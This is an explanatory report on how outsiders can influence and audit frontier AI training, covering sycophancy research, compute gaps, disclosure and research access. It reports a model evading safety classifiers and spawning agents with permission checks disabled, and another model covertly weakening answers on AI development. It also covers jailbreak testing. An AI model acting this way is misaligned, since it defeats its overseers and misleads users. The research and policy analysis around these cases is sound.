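# Academic Influence on Frontier AI Training and the Rise of External Auditing

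## How a frontier model is trained and where outsiders can reach it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models and keep most of the process private. This is a change for university researchers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that academics historically did most of their testing on systems whose data, methods and inner workings were openly available.

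An outsider can try to affect AI by changing how a model is trained, which means choosing different data or rewarding different behaviour and seeing what results. An outsider can also examine a model that a company has already made, and most auditing takes this form. How far auditing can substitute for changing the training depends on what an examination can reveal and when in the process the examiner gets access.

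OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, makes a good test case. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how it happened.

### From raw data to a running service

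Staff at the developer first decide which text to collect, what to filter out, and how to mix the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report for a September release, tells outsiders little about these decisions. Its section on training data and process takes up less than one of its more than 200 pages. Anthropic describes "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. It mentions removing duplicates and running classifiers over the data, but that section gives no proportions and no list of what the classifiers removed. Website owners have slightly more say than researchers, since they can identify Anthropic's crawler and tell it to stay away.

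The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict its data. This produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Company leaders decide when pretraining may begin and what must be ready first. Outsiders learned of one such decision from an essay on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he gives the main reasons as better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and what its makers intend.

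Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. As OpenAI describes it, the company first fine-tunes the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The resulting behaviour depends on which signals the company includes and how heavily it weighs each one. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Outsiders could not have learned this from the product itself, and it became public a week after the launch because OpenAI chose to write about it.

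Before launch, the company tests the candidate model itself. In 2025, OpenAI ran automated test sets and safety tests, had in-house experts talk with the model, and tried it with a small number of users. The test sets generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some experts thought it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests tracked flattery specifically. OpenAI weighed the experts' impressions against the favorable results and launched the model. Outsiders normally see only the results that a company publishes, but some get more access. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for its September release in-house but also engaged external evaluators to test different versions of the model, with and without its harmlessness training.

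Companies also use models internally, sometimes without any public release. They choose how soon a new model may help build its successor. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait. The public learns what happens during internal use only from the company's own summary. Anthropic reported, for instance, that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, where tests of public products would not cover them.

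At release, the company decides which safeguards to add to the model and which users they apply to. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is open to general users and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity; Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. An academic who asks Fable about a virus and gets a refusal may therefore be testing the safeguards and learning little about the underlying model.

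The product keeps changing after release. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not proactively announce the April one because it expected the change to be subtle. When an update goes wrong, a company can replace the model or change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on the Monday. For Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic relied on updates to the system prompt of its claude.ai service, which largely dealt with regressions in how the model handled talk of suicide and self-harm. It left changes in training to future releases. Both kinds of repair look the same to users, who see only that the answers change.

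### Four kinds of access

The depth of an outsider's access matters as much as the stage at which they get it. Casper and colleagues describe that depth with three terms from software testing and a fourth of their own.

Black-box access lets outsiders only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but this is enough to measure how often a model flatters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement and had another model grade the replies. They labelled each user claim for validity so that agreeing with a user who was right would not count against the model. Across 14 models, the rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Black-box testers can also run experiments, though only by changing the input. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message,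 the rate rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. With these a tester can ask how far a user's remark moved the model even where the answer stayed the same. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, did this with multiple-choice questions. They measured the lead, in log-probability, of the model's own answer over a wrong one, inserted a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the lead again:

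push = lead before the remark − lead after it

The answer can flip to B only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose the model favours C over B by 5 units and the remark cuts this to 1. A black-box tester records no effect, while a grey-box tester records a push of 4. Post-trained models flipped less often than the pretrained models they came from, but mainly because they started with larger leads. The remark moved them at least as much. A low flip rate can therefore look like resistance to flattery when it only reflects a large initial lead, which protects wrong answers just as well as right ones.

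White-box access lets an assessor examine a model's weights and internal activity and run experiments on them, including further training. The assessor can then check whether a model that has just agreed with a false answer still represents the correct one internally. Joswin and colleagues (2026), cited by Yao and colleagues, found that the more authoritative the source of a claim, the harder it is to read the correct answer from the model's hidden layers. This suggests that deference affects the model's internal processing, not just the politeness of its final wording. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, which lets an assessor run any process on the model without being able to copy its weights.

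Outside-the-box access covers what is not in the model: training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. A common explanation of sycophancy is that the people who rate answers for training prefer flattery. Testing this requires the ratings themselves, because they cannot be read from the model's weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human ratings and calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a dataset called Community Alignment. For false claims on moral and interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. The explanation fits some datasets but not others, so it is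 hard to tell whether it applies to a commercial model whose ratings are secret.

Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model, not simply a higher level of it. Someone can download all the weights of an open-weight model without knowing anything about its training data, and a visitor to a company might read its training plans without ever querying the model. Usage varies, and Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, which blurs a useful distinction between the model itself and the records of how its developers made it.

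### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. For example, sending a model thousands of prepared messages and counting the flattering replies counts as an evaluation, whether the company or a university does it.

Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures. A red-teamer might reword a request, insist, or feign distress to get the model to endorse something harmful. This can produce examples of failure, but it usually doesn't show how common they are. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove much either, because so many inputs remain untried.

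In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch. To check this promise, an auditor would ask for the tests, the results, the record of who approved each release, and interviews with the people involved. A low flattery score alone would not show that the company had kept its promise, since a model can score well by luck.

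This definition is demanding, and much of what is called an audit does not meet it. Casper and colleagues, writing two years earlier, used the word for structured evaluations in general, including the black-box tests that companies then allowed. Brundage and colleagues would call such tests third-party assessments. The narrower usage seems better, if only because readers who hear that a model has been audited will tend to assume that the auditor saw the company's internal records.

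Audits can also begin before a model is finished. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, proposes audits of training design, in which outsiders would assess the data, computing power and experimental plan, in some cases before a run began. This would bring outsiders much closer to the decisions that shape a model's behaviour, but they would still be reviewing the developer's plan. Apollo Research also held that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety.

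### Intervening and observing

Someone who controls training can vary only the reward and measure the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta did this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write two sets of grading rules for each, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. The rules favouring supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that "validate their views". A second model then scored candidate answers by these rules, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for the same prompt. This produced 40 versions of the model, trained identically except for the grading rules.

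After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained to favour a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, against 36.93% for their opposites. The difference was in the same direction in all 20 pairs and had grown from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it; 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Within this set-up, though, there is little doubt about the cause, because the experimenters introduced it themselves.

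An auditor given only one of the 40 finished models could measure its flattery quite precisely but would still have to guess what reward was used to train it. A neutral set of rules gave 37.89%, between the two averages, and different data or a different starting model could presumably have produced the same figure.

Comparing checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points in training, helps narrow down which stage produced a behavior. Yao and colleagues, at medical and university institutions, tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Caving in conversation appeared later. When a user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while the released models typically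 abandoned more than half of their weakly held ones. This points to post-training as the source of the caving, but the researchers say they cannot tell which part of post-training is responsible.

For frontier models, outsiders usually lack even the checkpoints. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. An outside tester could check the improvement by querying both models, but could not tell from the answers which training change caused it. The research literature has a similar gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence on reinforcement learning from human feedback as mostly observational and often unable to separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm that optimises it.

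Full records would help, but they might not be enough to identify the cause. OpenAI had all of its own records in May 2025, and it still offered only an "early assessment" that several changes, including the new feedback signal, the handling of memory and fresher data, may together have caused the problem. OpenAI could test this directly by training the update again with one change left out at a time. An auditor with every document could only recommend that test, and a university would need OpenAI's data and code, as well as far more computing power than it probably has.

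## The gap in computing power, money and staff

A university that wants to repeat a company's training run can estimate the computing power it needs with one multiplication. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the usual rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues popularised this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The rule is an approximation. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, only that fraction counts. The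 rule also leaves out the computation needed to generate the text that a model learns from during reinforcement learning.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens requires 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A research group with four GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, could finish this in 75,000 seconds, or about 21 hours, if each GPU sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same four chips about 20,000 years.

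That larger number is close to the latest published estimate for a frontier model. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, The New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations. The newspaper's figure for GPT-1, from 2018, was 18 quintillion. The research institute Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which it listed as the largest known run before the GPT-6 estimate appeared.

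| Training run | Compute in FLOP | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3 hours |
| The example above | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 21 hours |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 2,000 years |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 9,900 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 20,000 years |

The Claude figure comes from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who wrote in early December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said most of those released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that because McCandlish said only "most", Anthropic's largest models, Mythos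 and Fable, may have used more. His working estimate for Fable 5 is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the four GPUs about 6,000 years.

McCandlish's statement suggests that the gap in chips is smaller than outsiders assumed, though hardly small enough to help a university, and that the gap in knowledge may be larger. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, shows that Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning, has fallen steadily. If Anthropic achieved this with less compute than outsiders assumed, better data and methods presumably account for more of the improvement, and a university can't buy those.

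Training for longer on fewer chips does not help much either. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because chips and methods improve and a later run can overtake a slow one. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 32,000 GPUs to finish in 90 days at the speed assumed above.

### What academics have to work with

The figure of four GPUs comes from a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked academic AI researchers what hardware they could use for one experiment. It ran for three weeks in April 2024 and was shared through word of mouth, Twitter and university Slack channels. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days.

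Renting did not fill the gap, since 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Universities had a reason to buy machines instead, because a server with eight Nvidia A100 data-centre chips cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But researchers had to queue for these machines, for up to two or three days according to one respondent, and 41% of respondents could not spread a job across several machines in their cluster. One professor at a liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four gaming-class GPUs.

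The sample is small, and people with a grievance had a reason to answer. Still, the calculation above assumes faster GPUs than most of these researchers had. An A100 has a theoretical peak of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is below the assumed speed, and only one in ten respondents had access to the newer, faster H100.

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such hardware would take to train a model. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters that its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. The researchers timed a few training steps on each set of chips and used the results to estimate the time for a full run. With default settings, four A100s would need 41 days. The researchers then searched for faster settings, for instance by splitting the model's data across GPUs so that each chip had memory free for larger batches. This cut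 the time to 18 days, on a machine costing about $85,000. A similar model with 6.9 billion parameters would still take 170 days.

Newer data give a similar figure for the typical project. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median was four GPUs among papers that reported a number, but only about one in six did, and the sample includes papers from industry.

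*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to 2025 with 13,921 papers from three conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Among papers with usable hardware details, the share using one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025. Median peak speed rose from about 91 trillion to 1,248 trillion FLOP per second, almost exactly the peak speed of four A100 GPUs.

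That is roughly a 14-fold improvement in five years. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would come to some 3,000-fold over the same period. The first figure measures a machine's speed and the second measures the total arithmetic in a training run, but longer runs could close only a small part of the gap.

### Who builds the models and what they spend

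Academics still write most of the research. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 papers with a senior author in academia and 1,425 with one in industry. However, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it stands out for reasons such as performance, citations or wide use, so the count leaves out other models that academics certainly trained that year.

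The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows spending on the largest runs growing 2.4-fold a year. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, shows roughly tenfold growth after inflation since GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates include only the share of the hardware's lifetime that each run uses, but a university starting from nothing would have to buy or rent the whole cluster. At the $30,000 per H100 that Khandelwal and colleagues used in 2024, the 32,000 GPUs needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost nearly $1 billion, excluding the building and electricity.

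A US computing department at the 90th percentile spends $45.5 million a year on all its research, according to survey figures that Allen and Taufer cite. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is over $100 million a day, although much of it presumably pays for serving customers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Large cloud providers own most of the world's supply and will rent it to universities, but few grants cover the price. Grants are also getting harder to win. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded 26% of proposals in fiscal 2024 and 19% in fiscal 2025, while its total budget held steady.

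Researchers have also moved to industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70% of new PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Those figures predate ChatGPT and the hiring that followed it. The loss matters because large training runs depend on skills that people learn mostly through practice, such as keeping thousands of chips working together and spotting a run that has started to go wrong. Khandelwal and colleagues saw signs of an "expertise gap" in larger-scale training. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues had four actual contributors and lasted about four months. A team that size has little room for a full-time engineer, and Allen and Taufer describe faculty who already double as budget planners, project managers and compliance staff.

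### Why one affordable run is not enough

Even if a university found the money for one large training run, it would have only one model and nothing to compare it with. Comparisons can require many models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for instance, trained 40 versions of Llama to isolate the effect of the reward.

OpenAI suspected that three changes had made its model flatter users after a 2025 update. To test three such changes, and whether they do harm only in combination, a researcher has to train a version of the model with each possible combination, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, the researcher should train each version perhaps three times, for 24 runs in all. With the 21-hour model from the first example, this takes three weeks on four GPUs. With a model like Pythia-1B, at 18 days a run, it takes 432 days,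 which is longer than most PhD students would want to wait for one result.

This count assumes that everything works the first time. Hao and colleagues could compare published GPU numbers with the authors' own accounts for 140 papers, and in 46.4% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than they reported. Some of the extra GPUs may have run experiments that were left out of the papers. Preparation also takes computing time. Khandelwal and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours looking for efficient settings, or another three weeks on four GPUs, and they estimate that a group choosing settings blindly should expect training to take twice as long.

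Companies have enough computing power to repeat large training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many training runs the size of GPT-4's the largest data centre could complete in a month. At that rate, the 24-run experiment would take about a month at the scale of GPT-4, the best model of 2023. It is less clear whether a company would use its largest data centre for a month on such a question, since it has products to train and customers to serve.

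Without controlled experiments, a field can believe the wrong explanation for years. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited its success to its contrastive loss, the training objective that teaches it to match each picture with its caption. More controlled experiments three years later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Academic groups are well placed to do this checking because they don't have to ship a product. Many do it on small open models, but they can check only what they can afford to train several times.

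### Public computing

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers access to shared computers. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre's staff are now working out how a permanent national resource will run. Anthropic spends $35 million on compute and infrastructure about every eight hours, although the NSF award pays for running a service rather than for a frontier-scale cluster.

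An older NSF programme, ACCESS, gives out time on national supercomputers and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its current award ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer point out that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of these national machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Sharing therefore helps most where people already know how to apply and have staff to run the work.

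A respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that a Swiss national initiative would soon provide H100s for all the country's universities. The researchers checked and put the total at 10,000. At the speed used in the earlier calculation, all 10,000 GPUs would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about eight years for one of 10²⁷, and no other Swiss academic could use them during that time.

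A small part of the same machine would be much more useful. One hundred GPUs could train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in about 12 days, while a group with four would need ten months. Public computing on this scale can therefore make an otherwise impractical pretraining experiment feasible, though it falls far short of a frontier run. Computing credits from AI companies also help some groups, but the companies set the terms.

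### Whether compute matters as much as it seems

Some evidence suggests that academics can do without so much hardware. Chen and colleagues ranked NLP papers by the peak speed of the largest set of GPUs each paper reported. Between 2020 and 2023, each year's top 20% of papers accounted for 84–90% of the reported computing capability but received only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. Most highly cited papers came from outside that group.

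They also compared papers while adjusting for year, venue, topic, team size and the number of organisations involved. A tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of 3.52 percentile points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic in the same year. Hardware explained only another 0.42% of the variation in rank. With a broader ranking from the OpenAlex database, the rise was 1.26 points and could have been due to chance.

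The effect looks less trivial in raw citations, where ten times the hardware was associated with 61% more citations. Hao and colleagues also found that papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations. Neither team can show that hardware caused the extra citations, because well-equipped groups may also have better-known authors. Chen and colleagues could measure only the hardware that papers reported, not how long anyone used it. Still, their result is good evidence that a researcher with a few GPUs can write an influential paper.

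A high percentile rank is weak evidence that a researcher can study frontier systems, because it only compares papers with one another. If every university lost all access to frontier models, half of the papers would still rank in the top half. The data also omit experiments that nobody could afford to run. Marciniak (2026) writes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that groups without industrial-scale compute may do well at studying efficient methods, smaller models or applications, but still be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the largest systems.

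Chen and colleagues also point out that many researchers now use large models over the internet and report no hardware of their own. This kind of study needs little computing power, because it involves no training and answering a message takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models use about 450 billion parameters at a time. If so, putting the 3,298 flattery prompts from Bhattacharjee and colleagues to such a model, at 1,000 tokens per exchange, takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Four GPUs could do this in half an hour if they had enough memory to hold the model and Anthropic let anyone have a copy. In practice the model runs on the company's chips, so the researcher depends on its prices and permission.

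## Secrecy, terms of use and the permissions researchers need

Academics who want to influence frontier training need information and permission as well as chips. If a government gave a university the 32,000 GPUs needed for a frontier training run, the university's researchers could train a very large model. But they could not repeat a company's run, because they would not know which data to use, in what proportions, or which behaviour to reward. If they discovered a better method, the company would still decide whether to adopt it.

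### What companies keep back and why

For *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), Harrington and Vermeulen interviewed researchers and reviewed the practices of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that leading developers gave no access to training data, for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. A published list of sources could help copyright holders sue, and such suits can be expensive. Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

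A company may also need many experiments to find reward rules that work, and a rival who read those rules could use them immediately. Publishing them might also help people bypass a model's safeguards.

The main worry with checkpoints is security. A copy saved before safety training may answer dangerous questions that the released model refuses. Privacy is also a concern, because weights retain traces of the training data. Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026) point out in *Position* that an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, or even reconstruct some of the data.

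Without records of a company's failed training runs, a university may spend its small budget repeating a mistake the company made years ago. But companies have reasons to keep these records private, since releasing them would save competitors the same expense and some of the failures are presumably embarrassing.

These reasons vary in strength. Security is a good reason to guard a checkpoint, but it hardly explains hiding what share of the data was computer code. Competition could justify hiding nearly anything, and outsiders can't check how much a given disclosure would harm a company. Some of the objections would weaken if a company showed the material to a few researchers in confidence instead of publishing it. Harrington and Vermeulen proposed a programme in which an independent body would mediate such access.

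Even companies that release a model's weights often keep the rest secret. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### Measuring the secrecy

Wan and colleagues use 100 indicators to score companies on what they disclose. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. One of the 34 is whether a company names its five main sources of a given type of data. The other 66 indicators concern the model itself and what happens after its release.

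The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices and scored 13 of the companies. For six of the 13, including Anthropic, they gathered the information themselves. An AI agent helped with the search, and team members checked everything it found. Companies could also clarify their practices during the process.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
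| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| October 2023 indicators, reused in 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025, with new indicators | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM earned the 95. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies formed a middle group that averaged 36, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the economic effects of that use. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google and OpenAI, no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

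The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change. The researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies that scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the average is about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop, although five of the companies scored in 2024 had also left the index.

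Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest American developers want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

### What the terms of use forbid

Anyone who pays can query most released models, but they must first accept the company's terms. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research on safety and trustworthiness. For example, the terms barred researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (getting round their safeguards, usually with a cleverly worded prompt) to assess threats to US national security.

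A good safety test can look exactly like misuse. To test whether a model will help write malware, a researcher has to ask it for malware. The company may then suspend the account, perhaps halfway through a study, and Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers had an adequate appeals process. The terms also leave open the possibility of legal action. Even if a lawsuit is unlikely, a PhD student may reasonably choose a safer topic. Nobody can count the studies researchers dropped for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

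*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for doing so. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have similar protections through companies' voluntary promises, established customs for reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protections in AI.

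One objection is that criminals can call themselves researchers. A company could address this by making its promise to researchers depend on their conduct, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. The company would still have to tell researchers from criminals while a test was under way, which is why Harrington and Vermeulen recommended fast-track appeals for researchers whose accounts a company has suspended.

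Longpre's team reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection, even though many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. The team was campaigning for a policy change, and five of the brief's six authors also worked on the 2025 transparency index. Harrington and Vermeulen reached a similar conclusion about six developers, but chose them partly from the Longpre team's list, so the two reviews overlap. Both describe policies that are at least a year and a half old.

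Anthropic has since announced a programme on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible ways round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In the announcement, Anthropic promises to review submissions but does not promise to protect the people who make them from suspension or legal action. The programme also would not help someone who studies flattery or bias.

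Companies can also restrict research through the model itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without notifying users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The restriction probably still fell heavily on the few people who study training.

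Hidden limits can also make measurements inaccurate. An academic comparing how well different models write training code would have mistaken Fable's deliberate limits for a lack of skill. After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, had called the original policy "anti-science". He later wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he could now easily test whether the model was restricting him and could work with that, though he would still prefer a model without restrictions.

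Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI made the broader complaint that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. Visible notices do not address this. Anthropic defended the safeguard as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. That seems a better reason to limit anonymous customers than to limit academics whose identity and project the company could check.

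### From an award to the first experiment

Companies check some researchers' identities and projects through their access programmes. Most of these programmes offer credits, which pay for queries, or seats, which are user accounts on a paid plan. Anthropic, for example, has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific groups. Each developer decides who receives credits or seats, and Harrington and Vermeulen warn that it can favour research that suits its priorities or poses little commercial threat.

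Before running an experiment, a successful applicant still has to activate the account, find out whether their university allows the tool, and settle which students and data they may involve. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, uses the term "authorization gap" for having access but not yet the university's authorisation to use it as planned.

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and analysed the ten that met the study's criteria. AI companies ran six, universities or consortia ran three, and the tenth was the public NAIRR pilot. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements but found only three across all ten programmes. Nine stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution.

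The terms were much vaguer about what happened after an award. Six programmes did not state how long access would last, which makes it hard to plan a study that compares successive versions of a model. Where a programme did set a limit, typically a year, the time could run down while the university was still considering the request.

Seven of the ten programmes reported no measure of whether recipients used their access or achieved anything with it. OpenAI's ChatGPT programme for academics, one of the other three, gave figures for the use of ChatGPT in science generally. None of the six company programmes therefore reported how its own recipients had used what they received, so the number of seats a company announces does not show how many led to research.

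Lavinda used AI models to help code the documents, which means sorting their terms into categories, in two separate passes. To measure how well the passes agreed, the study used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For five programmes out of ten, the passes agreed on whether an award led directly to the intended use. Given how often each pass used each category, chance would have produced 31% agreement, so κ = (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.28.

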